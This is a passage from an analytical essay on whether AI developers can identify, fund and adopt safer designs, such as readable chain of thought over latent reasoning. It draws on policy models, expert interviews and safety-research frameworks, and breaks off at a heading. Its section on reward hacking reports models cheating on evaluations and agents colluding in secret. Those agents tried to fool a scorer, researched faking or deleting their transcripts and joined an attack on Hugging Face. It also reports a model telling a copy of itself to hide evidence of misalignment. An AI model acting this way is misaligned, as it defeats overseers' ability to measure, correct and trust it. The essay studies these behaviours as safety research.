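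Christiano says that several people independently found chain of thought within two months of OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed the idea before they trained the model. He also says that developers independently explored software for building agents several times, and that it became popular before it really worked.

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained why this might happen in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The basic ideas for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any PhD student could try them, so a breakthrough was unlikely to take much longer. He applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its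 answers. Researchers concerned about safety developed it, but Dafoe suggested that companies might have developed it without them about two years later, because an assistant that ignores what people want is a poor product.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten other groups each have an independent 20% chance of finding a certain technique within a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A researcher who finds it today therefore has only about an 11% chance of bringing it forward by more than a year, and a safety researcher who keeps quiet about it because it is risky has the same chance of delaying it that long.

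But independent discovery doesn't mean that only one design works. Several groups found chain of thought, which shows that it was easy to find, but a rival design may have been available at the same time. From 2016 onwards, many researchers also proposed the networks in Gwern's essay that adjust how long they compute. Both ways of computing for longer were available, so the history of discovery cannot explain which one companies adopted.

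A technique can be discovered well before it is widely adopted. According to Christiano, chain of thought spread slowly at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. Companies and funders could have decided how much to invest in it before it became standard, even though nobody could have kept it secret for long.

### Competition between companies and states

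Dafoe has a broader theory about why people's choices of technology often fail to last. He told 80,000 Hours that a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He argues that a group can ignore a technology until a rival gains from it, and then has to adopt it too or lose resources to that rival.

His main example is Japan. Early in the Tokugawa period, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make firearms, until people had forgotten how to make them. Japan lived this way for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannons could do to the shore, and said he would return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

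He also mentions Britain's electricity supply, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain had many small local power systems, which arguably suited its politics because localities controlled them. Around the Second World War, they became too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid.

Both choices lasted much longer than a safer AI design would need to. But as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, Japan was an island and hard to invade. An AI company has no such protection from its competitors. Japan also gave up an entire military capability, whereas an equally capable safer design gives up much less, perhaps only some computing time. The British case suggests that competition overturns a choice when the disadvantage becomes too great, so Dafoe's theory is a serious problem for safer designs with large disadvantages and a much smaller one for those with almost none.

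Dafoe doesn't think competition decides everything. Scholars of single inventions mostly find people making decisions, while scholars of whole centuries mostly find trends that no one chose, and he thinks both can be right at their own scale. In a crisis, a great deal may depend on the ideas and character of a few people, and he moved to DeepMind partly to advise such people. He also thinks companies and governments should ask, before a large investment, whether it will make it harder to change course later, although he suspects that people often exaggerate how much early choices matter.

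He calls differential technological development a very important idea but sees good reasons to doubt that people can do it. Someone has to find two paths that would both work with a little more effort, and then predict where each would lead. Knowing even one workable next step is enough to start a good business, so a safety researcher who finds two that nobody is pursuing is lucky or very perceptive. He advises looking for safety work that the market would not do in time, such as preparing for AI systems that can hide their real aims.

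### What competition rewards

In practice, the winning design depends on what buyers want, what regulators allow and what the available hardware can run, all of which can change, whereas these arguments all assume that everyone measures performance in the same way. Neural networks, for example, were uncompetitive when computing was expensive and dominant when it became cheap, though the basic method was the same. A chip that made either written reasoning or hidden loops cheaper to run could also change which design has the advantage, even if no researcher improved either one.

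Dafoe's example of AI assistants suggests that buyers already reward some kinds of safety, but they can reward only the kinds they notice. A model that behaves well while hiding other aims looks like a good product, so buyers have little reason to pay more for a design that would reveal those aims unless an accident or an independent test shows them the difference.

Regulators can reward things that individual buyers overlook. Airliners still carry pilots, even though human error now causes most accidents and Gwern thinks it unclear whether a human pilot makes flying safer overall. Stock exchanges halt trading after sudden price movements and have rules for reversing trades, which limits the damage when fast trading programs go wrong. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure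 to adopt them will remain.

The pressure to adopt the best-performing design is strongest when rivals don't accept the same limits. Gwern notes that the US military had firmly promised never to use fully autonomous drones, yet by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Participants in the discussion with Christiano disagreed about whether countries could keep such limits on AI. One argued that a country has good reason to ban a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, whatever other countries do. Another replied that even a small country with advanced AI might become the world's leading economic power within ten years, so one defector would be enough to undo the agreement.

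Christiano thinks technical safety work matters mainly because it reduces what governments have to ask people to give up. If researchers make a readable design almost as good as a hidden one, there may still be no company that adopts it voluntarily. But it would be much easier for a government to require it, and rivals would gain much less by breaking the rule.

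## The case that safer designs cannot be identified early enough

Before a government can require the safer of two designs, or a researcher can promote it, they have to know which one it is. Sceptics about foresight accept that designs may differ in risk, but doubt that anyone can tell which is safer until companies have already committed to one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that this rarely happens. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes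 his summary, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects become visible only after companies have turned them into products and many people use them. Similarly, researchers first try a new language model architecture on a small model, which can't do much harm whatever its design, so the trial reveals little about how a much larger version would behave. By the time a company has trained the larger version, it has already spent most of the money.

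Comparing two designs is easier than predicting everything a technology will do to society, which is the task Collingridge described. Researchers need to know only which design is riskier, and they can sometimes tell from how the designs work. For example, an overseer can read a written chain of thought more easily than a list of numbers, though it is harder to know how much safer this makes the whole system.

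Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake, rather than relying on better prediction. A developer who followed this advice might prefer a readable design even without being sure that it is safer, because people would be more likely to notice if it went wrong.

### Disagreement about what is protective

Informed people can also disagree about whether a technology raises or lowers risk, which Nielsen considers a major problem for differential technological development. One of his examples is the shield against long-range missiles that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts claimed that this seemingly pure defense would make the country more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. They also worried that the plan might provoke the Soviet Union into acting rashly.

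Nielsen's other examples include brain-computer interfaces. Some people told him these are obviously protective, because they could strengthen human thinking and help people keep up with very capable AI. Others find them just as obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence or dominate individuals.

In both cases, people disagree about who would control the technology and how others would react to it, which engineers can't settle by studying the device. Similar problems could arise with AI designs. Developers who believe a design is safe may give it more freedom than they would give a riskier one, and lose part of the benefit. But which of two equally capable designs is safer is a much narrower question than whether brain-computer interfaces will be good for humanity, so Nielsen's examples probably exaggerate the difficulty in the simplest cases.

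Nielsen agrees that people can often judge technologies already in use, such as flame-retardant building materials. His doubts are mainly about long-run effects. He was tempted to give up on long-range foresight and respond only to problems that are imminent or well understood, but he did not reach a firm conclusion. He advises regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work reduces risk and getting independent evaluations from people with different backgrounds. A funder who followed this advice would treat the choice of a safer design as provisional. This would limit the damage from a wrong choice, but researchers might be reluctant to spend years on a design that could lose its funding at the next review.

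### A model of two uncertain technologies

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) used a mathematical model to work out what a regulator should do when two technologies, A and B, compete and either might be harmful. Each technology improves in steps, each worth Δ. A fixed group of scientists divides its effort between the two, and more effort on one makes its next step more likely. Some businesses are better suited to A and others to B.

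Technologies A and B each do damage δ with probability μ and are otherwise harmless. Gans assumes that μ is at most one half. He also assumes that δ is between Δ and 2Δ, so a harmful technology is worth using after two steps but not after one.

The model has two periods. In each, scientists do research and businesses then choose between the technologies that have advanced. Nobody can learn whether a technology is harmful without using it. If a share I of businesses uses it in the first period and no harm appears, the probability that it is harmful falls to:

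**μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)]**

For example, suppose μ is 0.4. If half the businesses use the technology without harm, the probability falls to 0.25. If all of them do, it falls to zero. The probability for a technology that nobody uses stays at 0.4.

In the first period, a regulator can't raise expected welfare by promoting one technology over the other. A and B are equally promising and equally suspect, so the best policy is to split the scientists evenly, and the market already does this.

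Now suppose that A advances in the first period, B doesn't, and A turns out to be harmful. It may seem obvious that the regulator should move scientists to B, the neglected technology. But a second step for A would give it a net value of 2Δ − δ, while a first step for B would give it an expected value of Δ − μδ. (Both figures leave out the same factor for differences between businesses.) The regulator should put more than half the scientists on A if:

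**2Δ − δ > Δ − μδ, which means μ > (δ − Δ)/δ**

With invented values of 100 for Δ and 150 for δ, the threshold for μ is one third. If μ is 0.4, an improved A is worth 50 and a new B is worth 40 on average, so the regulator should favour A even though it is known to be harmful. Gans calls this policy doubling down, because it makes a harmful technology good enough to justify its harm. If μ is 0.2, B is worth 70 on average, so the regulator should favour it instead. If A had turned out to be harmless, the regulator would also favour A, since it would be safe and further developed than B.

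Promoting B helps in some cases. Scientists and businesses ignore harm to other people, so too many of them stay with A even when B is probably safe. Gans also finds that scientists can crowd onto the leading technology when neither technology is harmful, because they look at the average reward for working on it and ignore how little one more person adds.

Gans then compares the tools available to a regulator. Ideally, the regulator would tax each technology according to its expected harm, before any harm appeared. Gans thinks this could be practically and politically difficult, so he assumes regulators can tax or ban a technology only after it has proved harmful. His other option is liability, which makes the people who adopt or supply a technology pay for the damage it causes.

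A ban on research does worst, because businesses keep using the harmful version that already exists. A ban on use prevents this, but it rules out a better version that might be worth its harm. A tax allows businesses to adopt that better version. Liability does at least as well as a tax because it also gives people who adopt the untested technology a reason to consider whether it might be harmful.

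These results support the sceptics less than they first appear to, because Gans assumes that A and B are equally likely to be harmful. If researchers had even modest evidence that B was safer, the regulator would have a reason to promote it in the first period. The model assumes that researchers have no such evidence, so it cannot show whether they do.

In Gans's model, businesses and scientists can also switch between A and B at no cost. But people usually want to promote a neglected design early because they expect switching to be expensive later.

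Gans says that if the size of the harm, δ, is more than 2Δ, a technology known to be harmful is never worth using, and the case for bans becomes stronger. A catastrophe from AI would probably be in this range. Liability would be a poor remedy because no company could pay for the damage.

Gans also concludes that if research can reveal harm before anyone adopts the technology, it makes sense to look for harm first and to be more cautious about adoption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They ruled this out by theoretical analysis, which they could not have done safely by using the weapon.

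### A forecast about reward hacking

Language-model agents offer a recent test of how well people can foresee the results of AI designs. In 2023, Christiano thought these agents could reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared, because they would take steps people approved of and would not need a measurable goal.

METR (2026), the successor to the testing group that Christiano was advising, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

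The cheating also made it hard to measure how capable the model was. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

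METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more serious case from the following month, when OpenAI tested agents on breaking into software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

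Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers the test required. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had found the answers, so they did extensive research on faking or deleting parts of those transcripts. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up this check. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, describes the incident as a major warning shot.

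This was serious reward hacking by any reasonable definition. It is less clear whether the reward hacking came before human-level usefulness, because Christiano did not define that precisely. GPT-5.6 Sol could complete many programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, but METR did not believe it could fully automate AI research. Christiano also said only that agents could become useful first, not that they would. Even so, anyone who relied on his judgement would have expected much less cheating than METR found.

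One possible defence is that developers built a different kind of agent. The agents of 2026 still have the outer form that Christiano described, but developers now commonly train models on final results, as Habryka predicted. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them in ways that nobody would approve of.

Nobody has shown that this kind of training caused the attack. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether such misbehaviour comes from particular rounds of reinforcement learning. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

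Christiano's claim about the agents he had in mind therefore remains largely untested at this level of capability. His expectation about what developers would build was less accurate. A mistake about either can lead a researcher to promote the wrong design. For example, a researcher who improved language-model agents in 2023 because they seemed safe may have helped developers build systems without the features that were supposed to make them safe. Researchers need to predict both how risky a design is and how developers will change it after adopting it.

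Habryka predicted the change in training, so people could have foreseen it in 2023. But other researchers could not easily tell whether he or Christiano was right, because both were well informed and had the same systems to look at.

METR found it partly reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour and so might also detect something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

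Waiting for evidence of harm is less useful when the system can hide it, which is a problem for Gans's assumption that no news is good news. Suppose that every business uses the technology with a 40% chance of being harmful, and nobody sees any harm. Gans's formula puts the remaining chance of harm at zero. But if a harmful version would conceal the harm half the time, the remaining chance is (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6), or 25%.

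### Safety methods that apply across designs

If nobody can identify the safer design in advance, researchers may do better to work on protections that are useful whichever design developers choose. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a similar approach. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and want protections that developers can put in place quickly, so they concentrate on methods that fit how companies already train and run their models.

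They want to start by training the model to pursue the goals its developers intend. People may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are, so the model has to help judge it. For example, developers can have two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. They can also look for situations where the model behaves badly and add similar ones to its training.

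In case this fails, Shah and colleagues would treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company. Developers would limit what it can access, log its actions and have other AI systems monitor it. A monitor that uses little compute could check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

Shah and colleagues call their version of Collingridge's problem the evidence dilemma. Early precautions depend on limited evidence, so they are more likely to do harm or turn out to be unnecessary. For many technologies, developers do better to release them in stages and respond to problems as they appear. But if a harm would seriously damage humanity, developers have to address it before it appears. Shah and colleagues try to prepare for risks that could come from foreseeable improvements and leave more speculative ones for later. This approach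 depends on their assumption that AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps.

Some of these protections would work with almost any design. A company can restrict a system's access to the internet whether the system reasons in words or in numbers.

However, Shah and colleagues chose their methods on the assumption that current ways of building AI will continue, so some of them might not work for a very different design. Some also work better with certain designs. For example, Shah and colleagues write that a system would be easier to oversee if it explained its actions in a way people approve of. They call this a safer design pattern, meaning a choice that makes safety easier but may sacrifice something else. Another is to limit how much a model explores during training, which can stop it from discovering reward hacks but also from finding creative solutions. In their plan, these patterns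 support the main protections, and they want researchers to measure what is lost by using each one.

Researchers were discussing how safety problems depend on design before the current generation of language models. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) distinguished the kind of system people build, such as an agent or a chatbot, from the technique they use to build it. One of their examples is a program that sorts things into categories. People will probably struggle to understand its decisions if it is a deep neural network, but much less so if it is a simple decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit conditions. A tool for interpreting neural networks would add little to a decision tree that people can already read.

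Hernández-Orallo and colleagues listed 10 kinds of system, 14 groups of techniques and 22 groups of safety problems, then searched about 111,000 documents for terms from these lists. About 1,500 of the documents were research papers related to safety. Some problems appeared with only one group of techniques. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a system, appeared only with neural networks. But the search counted which topics researchers mentioned together, so it can't show that other techniques are free of those problems.

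Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also found that safety researchers took up a technique about five years after it became popular in the rest of the field. Work on representing knowledge as facts and rules was most prominent in AI research in the mid-1980s and in safety research in the early 1990s. The exact delay is uncertain because there were few safety papers. Sceptics could take the delay as evidence that people cannot recognise a technique's dangers until it is widely used. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think researchers neglected the safety of techniques that were not yet dominant. If so, the delay is weak evidence of what they would have found if they had looked earlier.

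## The case against advancing any capability design

Some people would oppose work on a safer design even if everyone agreed on which design was safer, because the work would still make AI more capable, bringing dangerous systems closer and leaving less time to prepare for them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, starts from the premise that safety research takes time and that people need enough time for it at every stage of AI development.

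*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way faster development uses up that time. Safety researchers can use AI systems in their work, but if companies develop AI twice as fast, they replace each generation of systems in half the time, and the researchers have half as long to use it. The paper is about actors racing each other, and a small team with a safer design would speed up development far less. But the formula for expected gain shows that such a team can also expect only a tiny gain, so even a slight acceleration could cancel it.

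### Soares's alternative

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to pay researchers to build benchmarks for language-model agents. She expected this to bring very capable AI sooner, but thought the benefit of knowing what agents could do outweighed the harm. To check whether her peers would want to stop her, she sent a survey to 47 experienced people who worked on existential risk from AI. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports that 30 replied. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

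Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, was one of the four. He agreed that people need to know what AI systems can do, but he thought benchmarks might give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for handling dangerous capabilities once they arrived. He expected people either to carry on regardless or to realise that they were in deep trouble, slow down and take another route, perhaps brain emulation. He therefore preferred that people work now on hard limits to capability in the present paradigm and on starting alternative ones.

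Soares hoped these alternatives would compete with what individuals can do on home computers, not with scaling, the practice of improving models by making them and their training runs larger. Presumably he chose this standard because large data centres are much easier to find and limit than home computers. His proposal relies on an enforced limit on a safer design's rivals, rather than on the premise that the design can compete with them. Without the limit, developers would have no commercial reason to use the alternatives.

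Starting a new paradigm also has dangers. *Foom & Doom 1* warns that researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful are already using public criticism of language models for their own purposes. The essay suggests that a future paradigm might need very little computing power to train, and perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, an estimate it calls unusual. If the estimate is even roughly right, limits on large training runs would not stop such a paradigm, and someone who promoted an alternative without understanding it well could make things much worse.

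Most people in Cotra's survey were less worried than Soares, but she had asked them about measuring agents, and the funding excluded projects to build more capable ones. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of whether they would support work on a safer design. Even Habryka, who leaned positive, thought a $5 million project to train a leading language model in many game environments would be bad. He thought projects to adjust existing models for less than about $1 million would probably do more good than harm.

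### A test for safety research

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose a more systematic way to distinguish safety gains from capability gains. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, and general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. A method clearly helps if it makes a model safer without making it more capable. If it also makes the model more capable, its effect is uncertain, because a more capable system can avoid some accidents but can also do more damage.

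Hendrycks and Mazeika call the side effect in model C a capabilities externality. They want researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and they advise the most cautious ones to add as little capability as possible. Adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, does well by this measure because it lowers their ordinary accuracy and makes them more expensive to train. Training language models on users' preferences does worse because users prefer smarter models.

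A project to build a better language-model agent would have trouble passing this test. Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist counts planning, reasoning, efficiency and sequential decision making as general capabilities, and a better agent improves most of them. They also ask whether a project advances safety along with, or as a consequence of, other capabilities. Supporters of safer designs often hope for this, because they want people to adopt the design for its performance.

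The result depends on what researchers compare the design with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's best model scores 50 for capability and 50 for safety, and a new design scores 60 and 58. Compared with today's model, the new design looks like model C. But if developers would soon have reached 60 for capability anyway, using a rival design that scores only 52 for safety, the new design looks like model B. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved by default, which allows the second comparison. An opponent can answer that this comparison leaves out the new design's effect of bringing a capability of 60 sooner.

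Critics also object to using a ratio. If one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability for the same labour, the first has the better ratio. But the second reduces risk more unless a unit of capability does at least nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. Researchers have no agreed way to measure safety and capability in comparable units. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) takes a more flexible view, accepting that a possible capability gain can be a reason not to do a piece of safety research at all, depending on the project and how much risk the researcher will tolerate.

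A later paper, *Safetywashing* (2024), compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and found that many of the scores correlated with general capability. A new design could therefore score better on safety just because it is more capable. This supports the rule of comparing designs at equal capability, which may make some of the apparent evidence for a safer design disappear.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future risks. They say safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can wait for the rest of the field to produce more capable systems. Waiting makes sense for someone who wants to test a safeguard, but not for someone who wants to influence which design the field uses, because others will have chosen the design by the time those systems exist.

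They also make an allowance for work others would have done anyway. To save time in an earlier project on moral behaviour in text games, they had made a language model generate text more efficiently. They admitted that this contributed to capabilities research but left the efficiency box on their checklist unticked, because other tools offered similar savings. The inventor of a safer design could make the same excuse, but if others would soon have invented it, the inventor can't claim much of the safety benefit either.

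### Days lost now and days returned later

Christiano made a rough estimate of the harm from speeding up language-model agents. In 2023, investors were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents were important for performance, he thought there would be a massive overhang, meaning an unused improvement that would raise capability quickly once someone invested in it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. Improving agents early uses up some of the easy improvements, which leaves fewer for later investors and slows later progress.

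Christiano guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day through better agents would give back about 0.5 days later. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now. By then, researchers could study failures in systems much closer to the ones they worry about, and governments would be responding to more capable AI. Measured in present days:

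**net value = (value of a later day × days given back) − 1**

With his figures, this is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days given back:

| Days given back later | Net value, if a later day is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 |

Speeding up agents could therefore waste a whole day or gain most of one, depending on how many days it gives back later, which nobody has measured. The result depends just as much on the value of a later day. If a later day is worth four times as much as a present one, speeding up agents breaks even when it gives back 0.25 days. If the two are worth the same, it produces a loss at every figure in Christiano's range.

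The estimate of zero covers only the effect of timing. Christiano would raise it to account for the safety benefits of agents and lower it because successful agents attract more money to the whole field. Even so, he advised against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

The overhang argument holds only if an area is neglected now and will attract investment later. Christiano points out that the average across all forms of progress must be zero days given back, because speeding up everything by a day makes everything arrive a day sooner. He expects neglected areas to be above this average and crowded ones below it. Agents are much less neglected than they were in 2023, now that OpenAI and Anthropic build their own. In a forum discussion after OpenAI released GPT-5, one participant thought reinforcement learning had already brought out much of what models could easily do. Another replied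 that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still helped enormously. If the first participant is right, early work on agents would now give back less time.

A neglected design can also stay neglected. If nobody would have made the easy improvements later, making them now isn't offset by slower progress later. Early success might even speed up later work by attracting people and money. Christiano had heard this argument about momentum but thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. He imagined that someone had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on many more but worse computers. He thought this would have reduced risk, because further progress would have been harder to make and easier to regulate. By 2023 he thought acceleration in general was harmful on average, though less so than many people feared.

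The argument is also weaker when computing power is scarce, as Second Thoughts says it is in 2026. Companies without spare chips can't scale up a neglected design as suddenly, so leaving it alone is less dangerous.

Finally, some preparations take years however capable AI becomes. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for a promising alignment technique and developing ways to verify how others use their computing power. Time available later may not be enough for these. For someone who thinks safety depends mainly on an international agreement, a day now could be worth more than a day in the future, and the sum would then be negative across Christiano's whole range.

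### Speeding up helpful capabilities first

Some safety researchers now argue for advancing certain capabilities. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to become able to take over safety research before they reach more dangerous capabilities, because they think it is safer to hand the work to less capable systems. Doing that research would require AI that is good at conceptual questions whose answers are hard to check. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* similarly argues that any international AI project should speed up helpful capabilities ahead of risky ones.

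*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* questions whether anyone can advance the capabilities that help safety research separately from the rest. Poor judgement on messy questions holds back both safety research and research on making AI more capable. The post's best example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers from a model. It worked on many kinds of task and helped lead to the reasoning models that companies sell today.

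The example also counts in favour of safer designs, because the same discovery made AI easier to monitor. Whether it reduced risk overall depends on what developers would have used instead, and how soon. Several people found the technique independently, so none of them deserves much blame or credit for it.

Greenblatt and Stastny's plan also depends on trust. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues that an AI system good at safety research is of little use if people can't rely on it to do the work honestly, and that honesty is more likely to be the obstacle than ability. Its author would rather work on alignment directly, for instance by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. This objection is weaker against a safer design, whose purpose is to make the system easier to trust. The author is not confident that speeding up helpful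 capabilities does more harm than good, and would reconsider if someone showed how to advance a narrow capability without producing a method that others could apply more widely.

### Inventing, publishing and declining

A researcher who accepts some of these worries still has several options, which speed up AI by different amounts. Inventing a safer design usually speeds it up the most, because a design that can compete is by definition a capability advance. A rough estimate from a forum discussion multiplies three numbers: the share of AI researchers who work on safety, how much they speed up capabilities compared with people who try to, and the ratio of the harm from a month of acceleration to the benefit from a month of safety progress. For ordinary safety work, the estimate uses 10%, 10% and 10, so the harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or 10% of the benefit. If the researchers were inventing more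 capable designs, the second number would be closer to 100%, the point at which the harm equals the benefit.

Comparing existing designs advances capabilities less than developing new ones does. A team can test which of two published architectures is easier to monitor without improving either, although the results may attract investment to both.

Publishing selectively reduces the downside further. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares supports interpretability research but recommends that researchers keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the most capable systems. They would share it freely within a network of people in different organisations who had promised not to use it that way. He admits that secrecy slows research, and guesses that the field is not yet close to such insights. Open publication also helps a field by bringing in new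 people and exposing mistakes.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a safer design than for interpretability, because the design reduces risk only if developers adopt it. A team could publish evidence that a design is easier to oversee and withhold the details that make it perform better. This would work best if the design already performed well enough that developers needed only a reason to prefer it. If performance was the obstacle, the team would be withholding the details that could get the design adopted. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* also warns that even vague details may be enough for others to reproduce a technique. It suggests that teams decide in advance how to handle dangerous findings.

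Declining to develop a riskier design adds no capability, and scientists in other fields have sometimes given up a line of research. But someone else may develop the design. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a 2026 forum post, argues that without regulation only cautious companies accept extra safeguards, which slow them down, so they lose investment and fall behind reckless ones. The same could happen to a company that turned down a more capable but riskier design. The post describes the claim that caution slows companies down as probably the weakest part of its argument, and notes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

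How much a company loses by declining a riskier design depends on how much better that design performs than the safer one. If it is only slightly better, a cautious company can refuse it and stay close to the leaders. If it is much better, refusing may give the lead to a company that cares less about safety, unless others refuse too. An individual researcher loses less by declining, but also delays the design very little if other groups are close to finding it.

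## Does written reasoning make a system safer than hidden reasoning?

A developer deciding whether to reject a riskier design needs to know how much risk that would avoid and how much performance it would sacrifice. Researchers have come closest to measuring both when comparing a written chain of thought with latent reasoning, which stays in the model's internal numbers and which the press often calls neuralese.

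An ordinary transformer makes one pass through its layers for each word it writes, so writing more words gives it more passes. A model with 100 layers that writes 20 words before it answers can do up to 2,000 layers of work in sequence, but after every 100 layers the result has to go through a word that people can read. Latent designs provide the extra work without the words, either by repeating some of the layers within a pass or by feeding the output of one pass straight into the next.

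### Repeating layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model that repeats layers, a design called recurrent depth. The model has 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The model has only eight layers. The first two turn the text into internal numbers, the next four form a block that can run many times, and the last two turn the result into a prediction of the next word. The block starts from random numbers. Each loop combines the block's previous output with the original input, which keeps the process stable, to produce a revised output. With 32 loops, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers for each word. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose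 how many to use.

The first two attempts failed. In one, the model's internal numbers became the same for every word. In the other, the model learned to ignore the output of the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one.

The third model did improve with more loops. On a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 23% with four loops, 33% with eight and 38% with 32. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, it scored 0% with one loop. With 32 loops, it scored 35% when the marking was strict about format and 42% when it was more lenient. The benefit levelled off sooner on easier tasks. The model also wrote out its working on this version of GSM8K, so looping doesn't replace the chain of thought. An overseer can still read what a looping model writes, but the model can do more of its reasoning between one word and the next.

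Geiping and colleagues compared this model with a twin that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looping model scored 10% on the maths test and the twin scored 2%. But the looping model had also used far more computation, and the comparison can't show whether an ordinary model would have scored higher with the same amount.

Geiping and colleagues say that training their looping model took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters on the same 0.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying billions of parameters by trillions of tokens gives a rough measure of that computation, about 26. The figure for OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, is 28. OLMo 2 scored 62% to 66% on the maths test and beat the looping model on all eight general benchmarks, though it was worse at programming. OLMo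 2's developers had chosen their training data more carefully, and the looping model was a first attempt at this scale, so these results are only weak evidence against looping, but they give developers no strong reason to switch to it.

### Continuous thoughts

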